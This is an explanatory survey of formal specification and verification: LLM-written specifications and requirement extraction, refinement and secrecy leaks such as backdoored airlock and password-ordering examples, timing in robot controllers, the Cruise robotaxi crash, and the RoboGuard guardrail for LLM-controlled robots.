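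A third kind of failure is leaving out what Jackson and Zave would call domain assumptions. One problem guarantees that all but one of the input rectangles share a common point, and asks for such a point. The specifications from GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini both checked that each rectangle's coordinates were within bounds but left out the guarantee. They therefore accepted three rectangles, none of which overlap. That input has no correct answer, so no program could be proved correct for it.

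GPT-5.3-Codex often wrote faulty specifications for problems it seemed to understand. For 187 of these problems, the researchers could also test whether it could write an ordinary program, and it solved 153. It was also inconsistent, getting only 202 of the 581 specifications right in all three runs. It often missed its own mistakes too, approving 49 of the 191 
specifications it was shown that compiled but were wrong.

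### From a document to a list of rules

The competition problems state every condition in the text, but engineers often start from a looser description and have to find the requirements in it first. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for this. The researchers tried it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on three robot descriptions, covering coffee delivery, carrying loads with a human guide, and factory work. They had written their own list of 71 requirements for comparison.

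In the first stage, the language model extracted 55 requirements from the description but missed 28 (39.4%) of the researchers' 71. The omissions included conditions that prevent endless loops, failure detection, and, in one scenario, the robot's battery charge and the human's fatigue. The language model also added plausible rules that were not in the description, such as a safe following distance. In the second stage, it selected the requirements that the formal model can express. It kept 49 of the 52 that qualified and wrongly kept 5 of the 19 that did not.

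The third stage translates requirements into queries for UPPAAL, a tool that checks models of timed systems. Of 72 queries, 69 compiled and 25 matched the researchers' own query exactly. A language model then judged the other compiled queries and accepted 31 as equivalent, which brought the accuracy to 77.8%. Exact matching alone would miss some correct queries, because `A and B` means the same as `B and A`, and a query can use either a robot's coordinates or its task status to check that it has arrived. But more than half of the queries counted as correct were accepted only by the judge, and in the factory scenario it accepted all 25 queries it checked. Given how many faulty specifications GPT-5.3-Codex approved, the true accuracy could be noticeably lower than 77.8%, though it is certainly at least 34.7%, the share that matched exactly.

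Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each stage on the researchers' correct input, so that mistakes in one stage would not affect the next, as they would in use. If 60.6% of the requirements are extracted, 94.2% of those pass the filter and 77.8% of those are translated correctly, about 44% make it through the whole pipeline. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the errors are independent and counts partly captured requirements as captured, but it suggests that most of the loss happens before anyone writes a formula. Missing requirements were also prominent among the spacecraft errors that Lutz studied.

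### Attaching the formula to the right objects

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, separate the logical form of a rule from the binding of its predicates. Their example is the instruction that a robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping. Many systems would turn this into:

`eventually(prop1 and eventually(prop2))`

The formula's structure is right, but `prop1` and `prop2` are placeholders. The robot's software calls the bookbag `backpack` and shipping `loading_dock`. Until something links the sentence's words to those names, nobody can check the formula against the robot's behaviour.

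An earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the logical form right in 100% of cases in all three test settings. It makes the connection by comparing the wording of the sentence with the names in the system, and once the researchers also required the correct objects, its accuracy fell sharply:

| Setting | Lang2LTL, form only | Lang2LTL, form and binding | GinSign, form and binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% | 98.3% |
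| Search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 38.8% | 95.0% |

The warehouse was hardest because people's words for its items differ from the names in the software. GinSign does better by turning an open question into two multiple-choice questions. It first chooses the predicate from the system's full list of four to seven. Each predicate takes arguments of fixed types, so `deliver` needs an item and a location. GinSign then chooses each argument only from the names of the right type, so it can't produce a formula in which the robot delivers a shelf if a shelf is not an item. A small language model is enough for both choices.

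The high scores depend on familiar names. When English and colleagues left the warehouse out of the training data, GinSign's score for choosing warehouse arguments fell to about 65% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong choices. The system also assumes that the list of names is complete and doesn't change, and it links words to names in software rather than to things in the world. At Three Mile Island, a perfect system of this kind would have linked "the valve is shut" to the indicator labelled as showing that, even though the valve was open.

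### Prohibitions without an answer key

Nearly all of these tests have a reference answer for each task, and few of the tasks are prohibitions. The planning problems state goals, the Codeforces specifications describe correct outputs, and GinSign's example is an instruction to fetch and deliver. Greenman and colleagues did include one prohibition, that the red light "cannot stay on for three states in a row", and the capture-the-flag rules had to keep players away from danger. It is unclear how well scores on the other tests predict accuracy on safety rules. Someone is likely to notice a mistranslated goal because the robot does the wrong job, but a prohibition that is too weak causes no visible error until the forbidden situation comes up.

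The reference answers also don't reveal a difficulty that arises when programmers translate an actual law. Speeding seems a good candidate for automation because it is a strict liability offence, which means that a driver who speeds is liable whatever the reason (*Strict-ish liability?*, on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog). Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti therefore asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Each programmer wrote a program to issue tickets based on the speeds a sensor in a car had recorded during an hour-long commute. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) describes the programmers as computer science students and the limit as 55 miles per hour.

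The measurements and the limit were both plain numbers, but the law did not specify how to count offences. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers explain that a program could treat each reading above the limit as a separate offence, or a run of consecutive readings as one. If the sensor takes a reading every second and the driver stays above the limit for ten minutes, the first program issues 600 tickets and the second issues one. If the driver slows to the limit for one second halfway through, the second program issues two. A police officer with a speed gun never faces this question, because they take one reading and write one ticket.

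The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Some of the programmers worked from a more detailed design that had undergone legal review, and their programs agreed more closely, though not completely. The legislators had never decided how many tickets such readings should produce, so no benchmark could have scored the other programs' totals as right or wrong.

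## What does formal refinement preserve, and what can it lose?

Even after an engineer has written the right formula and bound its predicates to the right sensors, the formula still has to be turned into a program. Engineers usually do this through a series of designs, and in each one they settle something the previous one left open, such as how to store a list or which of two permitted actions to take. Formal refinement means proving at every stage that the more concrete design obeys the more abstract one. Both designs are formal, so a computer can check the whole argument, which is impossible for the step from English to logic, but the proof covers less than people tend to assume.

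### Inclusion and simulation

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the usual definition of refinement, in which a concrete specification refines an abstract one if the abstract one permits every behaviour the concrete one permits. If A is the set of abstract traces and C the set of concrete traces, this means C ⊆ A. A refinement can therefore remove traces but never add any. For example, "print 7" refines "print any digit".

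The two levels rarely share a vocabulary, so Clarkson and Schneider add a function α that interprets each concrete trace as an abstract one. The condition becomes α(C) ⊆ A.

Most systems have far too many traces to compare one by one. Engineers compare single steps instead, using a simulation relation, which pairs concrete states with the abstract states they stand for. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, give a small example in B, a method for developing programs through proved refinements. The abstract machine remembers a set of numbers and reports the largest. The concrete machine remembers only one number:

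| | Abstract machine | Concrete machine |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S = {} | s = 0 |
| store(n) | add n to S | if s < n, set s to n |
| get | return the largest number in S | return s |

The simulation relation is s = max(S ∪ {0}). It holds at the start, when both sides are 0. If it holds before store(n), it also holds afterwards, because both sides become the larger of s and n. Whenever it holds and S isn't empty, both machines give the same answer to get. Together, these checks cover runs of any length. For example, after a user stores 4, 9 and 2, S is {4, 9, 2}, s is 9, and both machines answer 9.

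### Why safety properties carry down

Let P be a safety property in the abstract vocabulary that every abstract run satisfies. Suppose some concrete run, read through the simulation relation, violates P. Because P is a safety property, the violation occurs within finitely many steps, and no later step can undo it. The simulation relation matches those steps with steps of the abstract system, so some abstract run begins with the matching steps. That run also violates P, which contradicts the assumption, so no concrete run violates P.

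Some simulations also allow silent steps, which change the concrete state but match no abstract step. The proof still works, provided that P, unlike formulas with *after*, doesn't depend on the number of steps.

For whole traces, α(C) ⊆ A and A ⊆ P imply α(C) ⊆ P, even when P is a liveness property. Matching single steps does not guarantee liveness, because a program that takes silent steps forever can pass every check without finishing anything.

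An engineer can thus prove on a one-page model of an airlock that its two doors are never open together, and expect the result to hold for the code. But the theorem applies only to conditions on individual traces that the abstract vocabulary can describe, which excludes much of what people want from a machine.

### The secret bit

Consider a program that holds a secret bit h and prints any bit. One way to refine it is to print h. If we write each trace as a pair, with the secret first and the printed bit second, the two programs have these traces:

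| Program | Traces |
|---|---|
| Print any bit | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
| Print h | (0,0), (1,1) |

Both traces in the second row also appear in the first, so inclusion holds. Someone who sees the abstract program print 1 learns nothing about the secret, because (0,1) and (1,1) are both possible, but someone who sees the refined program print 1 knows that the secret is 1.

A monitor that watches a single run can't detect the fault. The trace (1,1), for example, is also a legitimate run of the abstract program, one in which it happened to print 1. Secrecy depends on which other runs were possible. One way to state this is that for any two traces in the set, the set also contains a trace with the secret of one and the output of the other. The abstract program meets this condition, but the refined program doesn't, because its set contains (0,0) and (1,1) but not (0,1), which the refinement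 removed.

Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on a whole set of traces a hyperproperty. They show that refinement by inclusion preserves exactly the hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies the condition, so does every subset. Every ordinary trace property is subset-closed, but secrecy as just stated is not.

Other requirements can fail in the same way. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a mean response time of at most one second over all runs. If a system has three equally common runs with response times of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 seconds, the mean is 0.9 seconds. A refinement that removes the fastest run raises the mean to 1.15 seconds, even though the abstract system permitted both remaining runs.

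The earlier definition of "too weak" and "too strong" compares sets of traces, which gives a misleading diagnosis here. The program that prints h lacks two traces that people meant to allow and adds none, so it counts as too strong. That suggests a loss of convenience, but the actual harm is that the program reveals the secret. For requirements like this one, people have in mind a set of acceptable *systems*, which a set of acceptable runs can't represent.

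### Programs that do nothing

Under trace inclusion, a program that does nothing, like the arm bolted to the floor, refines any specification that contains only prohibitions. Step-by-step simulation is even more lenient because it checks only the steps that the concrete program takes. A program that takes no steps therefore passes, whatever the abstract program was supposed to achieve.

Liveness properties therefore need a separate proof. Engineers can produce an empty program by accident, even though nobody would deliver one that was obviously empty. Jaeger and Hardin recall a well-known database of people, developed in B, in which every new person must have a father and a mother. The database starts empty, so no first person can ever be added.

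### Two meanings of "may"

Suppose the specification for the robot cell includes the sentence "A person in the cell may leave through the gate or through the opening." A builder who bolts the gate shut removes every trace in which somebody leaves by the gate and adds none, so the result is a correct refinement under trace inclusion.

It would be a reasonable one if "may" gave the implementer a choice, as in "the program may store the list in either order". Here it gives the user a permission, and the user needs both exits to stay open. Liveness properties don't express this permission. "Everyone eventually leaves" holds even if the gate is bolted, and "someone eventually leaves by the gate" would require someone to use it. The permission means that whenever a person is inside, some possible continuation leads out through the gate. This is a condition on the set of traces, so removing traces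 can break it, as with the secret bit.

Some formal methods define refinement to fit the user's reading of the specification. *Calculating modules in contextual logic program refinement* explains that in logic programming, where a program's possible results are the answers to a query, a refinement must still return all the answers. Most other methods let the implementer make any choice the specification leaves open.

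A similar ambiguity affects cases that a specification leaves out. Jaeger and Hardin describe a file system whose read operation has the precondition that the file exists. During development, this works as a contract under which any caller must prove that the file exists. If a caller breaks the contract, the specification guarantees nothing, so the implementer can make the operation do anything. In their example, a malicious developer makes the operation respond to a request for a missing file by creating a file that contains a secret and that only an accomplice can read. The proofs still succeed because they cover only calls that meet the precondition.

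When the finished program runs alongside unverified software, callers may violate the precondition, and the implementer is still free to let the operation do anything when they do. Jaeger and Hardin therefore recommend replacing the precondition with an explicit test, so that the operation must do nothing if the file is missing. The loop that treated a missing light-curtain reading as "clear" also needed an explicit rule for that case.

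### One step that becomes several

The airlock is also one of Jaeger and Hardin's examples. Its abstract specification has an invariant, a condition that the proofs must maintain, which is that the two doors are never both open. The operation that opens door 1 first checks that door 2 is locked. They show that B accepts this refinement:

```
open_1:
    if door_2 is locked:
        open door_1
        if attack:
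            open door_2
            wait
            lock door_2
```

The variable `attack` stands for any trigger that a malicious developer chooses. While the program waits, both doors are open, which endangers anyone in the airlock. But B requires the invariant to hold only before and after each operation, and it holds at both points. This doesn't contradict the preservation theorem, because the traces compared in B leave out what happens during an operation.

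The same gap can arise without any malice. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, give an example from an operating system with several processors, in which programs called threads send each other messages through queues. A policy allows thread 1 to send to thread 2, thread 2 to send to thread 3, and thread 3 to send to thread 1. It allows nothing else. In the abstract specification, sending is a single indivisible step that checks the policy and adds the message to the queue if there is room. A careless implementation also counts attempts:

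```
send(receiver, message):
    attempts[receiver] += 1
    if the policy allows it:
        add message to the receiver's queue
    else:
        attempts[receiver] -= 1
```

Suppose that thread 1's counter is 5 and thread 2 tries to send it a message, which the policy forbids. The counter goes up to 6 and back to 5, and the message is not delivered. A proof that compares only the states before and after the call shows no difference. But thread 1 may be running on another processor, and if it reads its counter while the value is 6, it can detect the attempt. Thread 2 can then pass forbidden information to thread 1 by attempting to send for a 1 and not attempting for a 0.

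On a single processor that finishes each system call before starting anything else, thread 1 could never read the counter at that moment. Whether this code leaks therefore depends on the hardware. That the processor works this way is a domain assumption in Jackson and Zave's sense, and moving the unchanged code to a newer machine can make it false.

### One value with several representations

Abstract specifications often use a set, which has no order, where the program must use a list. Jaeger and Hardin give the example of a login system with an operation that returns all the accounts. Its specification accepts any list that contains each account once. A malicious developer can make the program return the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before some guess, and in descending order otherwise. Both lists represent the same set, so both satisfy the specification.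 By changing the guess with each request, an attacker can halve the number of possible passwords each time, so a million possibilities would take about 20 requests.

They build a similar trap in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, by letting every even whole number stand for false and every odd one for true. A function that should depend only on whether its input is true or false can then also depend on which number it receives. In their example, 0 and 2 both mean false, but the function returns false for 0 and true for 2. The specification never required inputs with the same meaning to give outputs with the same meaning, perhaps because this seems too obvious to mention when there are only two values.

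Sorting accounts by password would have to be deliberate, so these examples matter mainly to people who must certify software from a supplier they don't trust. Honest engineers are more likely to cause a leak by adding a detail that the abstract specification has no term for. In a second version of the leak that Sun and colleagues describe, `send` reports an error when the receiver's queue is full. The abstract operation reports nothing, and a simulation relation that compares only the contents of the queues doesn't capture the difference. Thread 1 may send to thread 2, but thread 2 must not send anything back. Thread 2 can still signal to thread 1 by emptying its queue or leaving it full, because thread 1 can keep trying to send and see whether it gets an error.

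Sun and colleagues found this leak in a published standard, the multiprocessor version of ARINC 653, which specifies operating systems that keep the applications on an aircraft's computer separate. The single-processor version had the same leak. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, had examined that version and three operating systems built to it, and found six hidden channels through which information could leak.

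Sun and colleagues closed the channel by having the system silently discard messages when the queue is full. They proved that the repaired version is secure, but its senders no longer find out when a message is lost. On an aircraft, that could be a worse fault than the original channel, and a proof of secrecy doesn't show which fault matters more.

### Refinement that keeps secrets

One response is to require that any two runs of the abstract program that look the same to an outsider at the start keep looking the same, whatever their secrets. This is stronger than requiring only that the output could have come from another secret. The stronger condition is subset-closed, because removing traces can't create a new pair that differs, so every refinement preserves it. It is also easier to check, because engineers can run two copies of the system side by side and treat the condition on pairs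 of runs as an ordinary safety property of the combined system. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend this technique to a larger class of hyperproperties, including those they have seen used for security.

However, the condition also rejects harmless programs such as "print any bit", because two runs can print different bits by chance. If a program needs to be unpredictable, its author can specify a fair coin flip instead of a free choice. McIver and Morgan point out in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* that only a fair coin flip refines a fair coin flip. A program that prints h doesn't refine the coin flip, because it always prints 1 when h is 1. But the implementer then has to supply real randomness with exactly the stated probabilities.

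*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) keeps the free choice and changes the definition of refinement. Its programs have a visible variable v and a hidden variable h, and the new definition also tracks the *shadow*, the set of values that h might still have as far as an adversary can tell. Every outcome of the refined program must have the same v and h as some outcome of the original, and a shadow at least as large. Suppose h could be 0 or 1. A program that sets v to an arbitrary bit leaves the shadow at {0, 1}, but one that sets v to h shrinks the shadow to h's actual value, so the second program does not refine the first.

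To keep the usual laws of refinement, Morgan has to assume an adversary who remembers every earlier value of v and sees which branch the program takes. A program that copies h into v and then overwrites v with 0 looks safe if the adversary sees only the final value. But if the next instruction sets v to any value, a programmer may delete the overwriting as pointless and then refine "any value" to "the value v already has", which is h. Both changes can remain legal only if the original program already counts as leaking.

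Programmers can avoid this by declaring part of a program atomic, which hides its intermediate values from the adversary, but then they can't refine that part any further. The method also covers only sequential programs without loops. Morgan uses it to derive a real protocol in which Bob receives one of Alice's two messages, Alice doesn't learn which one, and Bob learns nothing about the other message. Ordinary refinement would also allow a program that sends Bob both messages and lets him pick, which the shadow rule rules out.

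Compilers carry out refinements like these automatically. If a program overwrites a password in memory after using it, an optimising compiler may remove the overwrite because the program never reads that memory again. The program's output stays the same, but the password remains in memory, where an intruder could find it. Secure compilation aims to ensure that an attacker who interacts with the compiled program learns no more than the source program would have revealed. To achieve this, the compiler has to give up some optimisations, and its designers must decide what an attacker can observe, such as memory contents or running time.

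Morgan's method doesn't cover concurrent systems like the message queues. For these, Sun and colleagues strengthen the simulation relation. Two concrete states must look alike to a thread exactly when the corresponding abstract states do, which rules out the error message about full queues. Each concrete step must either match a particular abstract step by the same thread or be silent, changing nothing that another thread can see. In the secure version of `send`, every step before the thread releases the queue's lock is silent, because no other thread can look at the queue until then. Releasing the lock matches the abstract send step. Increasing the attempt counter is neither silent nor a match for any abstract step, so the proof correctly fails there.

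The method requires the same thread to take both steps. Without this requirement, it could miss a faulty check that let thread 1 send to thread 3. It could match that step with a permitted message from thread 2 to thread 3, which has the same effect on the queue.

The extra work was small in the two systems they verified, the ARINC 653 message service and a sealed-bid auction. The security-specific parts of the proofs took 48 and 46 lines, compared with 848 and 620 for the simulation. Verification took four and three weeks, respectively. But both systems use locks, which make it easy to see which concrete step matches which abstract one, and the implementation models have only 260 and 202 lines.

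The method doesn't allow the abstract program to make free choices that a thread can see, so "print any bit" doesn't count as secure to begin with. It also ignores timing, which can leak secrets. Jaeger and Hardin show that even after they tighten the login system's specification so that the list can depend only on the set of accounts, a developer can make the program pause for 10 or 20 units of time depending on the password.

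A condition that guarantees secrecy can be too strong. In *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, Kammüller adapts Morgan's shadow to a public flight tracker that must not reveal which places aircraft avoid. The tracker shows the planned route and hides the detour. A refinement that also displays each aircraft's speed, calculated from its real position, reveals the detours and does not meet Kammüller's conditions. But a refinement that only adds a secret label for sensitive flights does not meet them either, even though it leaks nothing.

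### Is it a paradox?

Researchers call the loss of secrecy the "refinement paradox". McIver and Morgan remark in a footnote that it is "of course not a paradox", since ordinary refinement doesn't preserve speed either. A very slow sorting program is still a correct refinement of "sort this list". Jaeger and Hardin also think the name may be an overstatement. Refinement preserves the properties that a specification *describes*. It isn't meant to preserve properties of the specification itself, such as how much it leaves open. The secret was safe in the abstract program only because the output was left open, and refinement is meant to settle such choices.

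The computer scientist Bill Roscoe blamed the specification instead. McIver and Morgan quote him as saying that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. On this view, "print any bit" was never secure, because it always allowed printing the secret.

Roscoe is right if "any bit" means that the specification's author doesn't mind which bit the program prints. If "any bit" means that nobody should be able to predict the bit from the secret, the specification was sound and the refinement broke it. The formula is the same in both cases, so "ambiguity" would be a better name than "paradox". An author who wants the second meaning has to state it as a separate requirement, including who can observe the program and what they can see.

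## Where do robot controllers depart from the safety rules they implement?

To follow even a simple safety rule like "keep clear of people", a robot controller has to detect people, allow for the time the robot takes to stop, and choose what to do when someone comes too close. Most refinement proofs leave out the stopping time, but a robot's designer has to account for it because a person keeps walking while the program computes.

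### What a tenth of a second costs

For a fixed machine such as the press, "keep clear" becomes a minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard. This distance is the approach speed multiplied by the total stopping time, plus an allowance. ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning safeguards, sets the approach speed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand.

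Suppose an arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop after someone breaks the light curtain's beam, and the allowance is 0.85 metres. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the curtain must be 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 metres away. If the control loop becomes 0.1 seconds slower, the distance grows to 1.81 metres. Each further tenth of a second adds another 16 centimetres, or 20 for a reaching hand. A programmer who adds a filter to smooth the sensor signal may cause such a delay without changing the line of code that stops the arm. Unless somebody then moves the curtain, it will be too close.

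The cost is higher if the robot itself moves. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved conditions under which wheeled robots avoid collisions, using a logic that covers both the program's decisions and the physical motion between them. Let the robot's speed be v, its acceleration A and its braking power b. Its controller decides at least once every ε seconds, and people move at no more than V. In the worst case, the robot starts to accelerate just as a person turns towards it, and can't reconsider for ε seconds. It may accelerate only if its distance from the person is greater than

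v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

The first term is the robot's braking distance, the second is how far the person walks while the robot brakes, and the third is everything the delay adds. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second that can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared, near people who walk at 1.6 metres per second, the distance is 2.63 metres if ε is 0.1 seconds and 3.18 metres if ε is 0.2. The extra tenth of a second now adds 55 centimetres, because the robot covers ground during the delay and gains speed that it must then lose by braking. Without an upper limit on ε, no distance would be safe, because the controller might never run again.

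### Timing in open-source robots

Chur, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) examined how real robot software handles such delays in *Beyond the Control Equations*. They searched GitHub for projects that use ROS, a widely used framework for robot software, and found 450 candidates. They discarded hardware drivers, robots steered by joystick, projects without documentation, and projects for the older ROS 1 with fewer than five GitHub stars. The remaining 141 projects contained 184 controllers, mostly for wheeled robots, drones and robot arms. An expert in control theory read most of the code.

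Control theory often treats time as continuous, but programs run in steps. Engineers have standard methods for converting one into the other, but Chur and colleagues found none of them in the controllers that work without a mathematical model of the robot. The most common type, PID, accounts for 55 of the 184 controllers. It sets the motor command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The programs estimate this rate by dividing the latest change in error by the time since the previous step. If sensor noise shifts a reading by 1 millimetre, it shifts the estimated rate by 0.1 metres per second when the steps are 10 milliseconds apart, but by 1 metre per second when one step runs late and the next follows after only 1 millisecond. Chur and colleagues saw no filtering or other correction for this.

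The usual safeguard was a check for impossible values. One controller returns a command of zero if the time step is exactly zero or the error isn't a valid number, but a step of 1 millisecond passes this check. Returning zero isn't always safe either. It stops a wheeled robot, but it lets an arm drop if the command sets the motor force that holds the arm up.

Some controllers that convert a desired speed into wheel speeds handle stale signals better, braking if the latest command is older than a set limit. The limit still needs a justification, since a robot moving at 1 metre per second with a half-second limit travels half a metre on an old command before braking. Another 21 controllers plan ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step, but only one of them limits the solving time.

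Chur and colleagues found evidence of testing in 90 of the 141 projects. This count is generous, because they accepted a simulator's configuration file as evidence that someone had run the simulator. Simulation appeared in 78 projects, unit tests in 18 and integration tests in 7. Only one project came with predefined test routes, and the unit tests mostly checked things like whether the wheel radius had loaded correctly. None tested how a controller's output changes over time, so none would reveal that a robot stops too late.

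The study looked for missing safeguards and found that developers rarely write down and test their timing assumptions. It did not count accidents, so it does not show how often anyone gets hurt. Many of these projects may never have run near a person, and industrial robots normally have a separate safety controller that can stop them whatever the motion software does.

### A verified controller and an operator it may not see

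In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), Gleirscher and Calinescu designed a separate safety controller for a welding cell at a British company. An operator and a robot arm exchange parts across a workbench, and the arm takes them to a spot welder. A laser range finder monitors the area around the welder, and a light barrier monitors the workbench. Gleirscher and Calinescu described the cell, its hazards and the possible responses. Software then generated the possible controllers from this description and selected one by criteria such as risk, productivity and nuisance to the operator.

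Gleirscher and Calinescu's model represents the state of the world separately from the sensor readings. For the hazard of a person close to the active welder, it has one predicate for the operator actually being at the welding spot and another for the range finder reading "close". The controller reacts only to the range finder reading. In the model, the operator has a 10% chance of entering the cell while knowing that the machines are running, the range finder has a 5% chance of missing this, and an unhandled hazard has a 20% chance of ending in an accident. Together, these probabilities give one accident by this route per thousand opportunities. Gleirscher and Calinescu had no data from the factory and guessed the probabilities. If the range finder actually fails twice as often as they guessed, the accident rate doubles.

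They verified, among other things, that a production cycle can finish and that the available responses lead from every hazard back to a safe state. They also calculated the probability of returning to safety without an accident. With the selection criterion that worked best, this was 100% in six of seven versions of the model and at least 95% in the other. But the calculation starts from states where the controller has already sensed a hazard, so it leaves out every case where the range finder misses the operator.

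The 100% also depends on the controller acting before the operator. The software chooses the operator's actions along with the controller's, and the best criterion rewarded only the controller's, so the controller always acted first. Gleirscher and Calinescu justify this by noting that a controller is usually much faster than a person, and they assume that trained operators make mistakes but don't act maliciously. When they selected for productivity instead, four of the seven versions contained at least one hazardous state from which an accident was certain.

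One of the properties they list would prove almost nothing as printed. It is supposed to establish that the controller immediately detects the hazard on every path, and the formula amounts to this:

`on every path: eventually(sensor_reports_hazard implies next hazard_registered)`

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so every run satisfies this formula at the start, before any hazard has arisen. The formula lacks the *always* that the English sentence calls for, the operator people most often left out in the tests with coloured lights. The omission may be only a misprint. But even with *always*, the formula's condition would be the sensor's report, not the hazard itself as in the English sentence.

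In a follow-up, *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues translated the controller into executable code. They ran it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, and checked the verified properties again as it ran. In the 2020 version, after someone had entered the safeguarded area, the machines could resume only once the operator had left and acknowledged a warning. The 2021 version dropped the acknowledgement, so the decision to restart depends on the sensors alone. This is dangerous if they can stop detecting someone who is still there, as the light curtain did.

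### Detecting that the model no longer fits

Mitsch and colleagues' proofs also assume that people move no faster than V, the brakes deliver at least b, and the controller runs at least every ε seconds. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and André Platzer, turns the verified model into monitors that check such assumptions while the robot runs.

The model deliberately leaves much open, such as where a person walks next, so many states can follow any given one. Before the robot is used, ModelPlex derives an arithmetic condition on two successive sets of measurements and proves that, if the condition holds, the model allows the change from the first set to the second. The robot then only has to insert the numbers. If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies and a fallback takes over, such as full braking.

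If the model limits people to 1.6 metres per second and the robot checks every 0.1 seconds, a person it is tracking can move at most 16 centimetres between checks. If a runner has moved 30 centimetres, that movement is impossible in the model, so the robot brakes. Another monitor checks the controller's decisions before the robot carries them out. In the earlier example, the robot needed 2.63 metres of clearance to accelerate. If an unverified route planner sends a command to accelerate when a person is 2.5 metres away, the monitor blocks it. The robot can therefore use complicated planning software that nobody has verified.

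The first monitor can't detect the runner until the runner has moved, and by then there may be too little room left to brake. It also compares measurements only with each other, so a person no sensor has detected doesn't trigger it.

The model can instead include the bad case. Mitsch and colleagues proved a version of their condition for robots whose brakes deliver only part of their normal force, for example on a slippery floor. If the brakes might deliver only half, the required distance in the example grows from 2.63 metres to about 5 metres. A robot that always kept this distance could hardly move in a busy corridor, so the condition would usually be too strong.

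### Stopping, and what comes after

Before proving that a robot keeps clear of people, Mitsch and colleagues had to decide what "clear" means when people also move. A person can always walk into a stationary robot, so no controller can rule out every contact. They define four versions of safety:

| Version | What the robot must do | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Never touch an obstacle | Obstacles never move |
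| Passive | Touch nothing while it is moving | They have a known maximum speed |
| Passive friendly | Also leave others room to stop | Their braking power and reaction time are known too |
| Passive orientation | Touch nothing while moving, except something outside its field of view if it was driving cautiously | They have a known maximum speed |

A robot that stops directly in front of a cyclist satisfies passive safety, even if the cyclist can't avoid hitting it. Passive friendly safety forbids this, but the robot's designer then needs to know how well cyclists brake.

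A robot that stands still in a suitable place satisfies all four versions. On a road, standing still can cause another crash, so designers of driverless cars specify a "minimal risk condition", a stable state that the car should reach after a failure or a collision. Programmers then have to write the code that gets the car to that state.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

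Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to their report, published in January 2024, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The logic that followed amounted to this:

```
after a collision:
    if the type of impact calls for an immediate stop:
        stay where you are
    else:
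        pull over out of traffic
```

Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped the side of the vehicle, because it clears the lane. The software therefore decided whether to pull over based on its estimate of how the car had been hit. Here it translated the requirement to reach a safe state into pulling over, which was safe only if nobody was under the car. It had lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still visible to one of the side cameras.

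Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) criticises both the car's inaccurate picture of the scene after the collision and the strategy of relying on a minimal risk condition in complicated situations. A careful human driver who had just hit a pedestrian and could no longer see her would suspect that she was under the car and would not move. The software stopped treating the pedestrian as a reason to stay put once she disappeared from its picture of the scene. This is the same kind of error as treating a missing light-curtain reading as "clear".

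In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds after a collision. A rule to stay put after every collision would be easy to check but too strict, because it would leave a car on a tram track after another car clipped its mirror.

### Rules that a language model writes for each scene

Cruise's engineers could list the types of collision in advance, but when a language model controls a robot, users can ask it to do almost anything, and it may be working in a building its designers have never seen. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail that derives its formal rules from the robot's current surroundings.

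RoboGuard starts from a few sentences, in the main experiments rules to respect privacy, to harm nobody and to avoid hazardous areas. The robot maintains a map of regions and objects, such as `construction_area_1` or `person_2`. A language model reads the sentences, the map and the list of commands the robot accepts, and then writes temporal-logic formulas that apply the sentences to this map. One might be:

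`always(not goto(construction_area_1))`

This model never sees the user's messages, so a user can't prompt it to drop a rule. A second language model plans the robot's actions, and an ordinary program checks the plan against the formulas. If the plan violates them, RoboGuard replaces it with one that complies. In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a formula that forbade driving to that person.

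Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. Any error must therefore lie in the formulas, the map or the way the robot carries out its commands. In their experiments, the failures came from formulas that the language model got wrong or left out, for example when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

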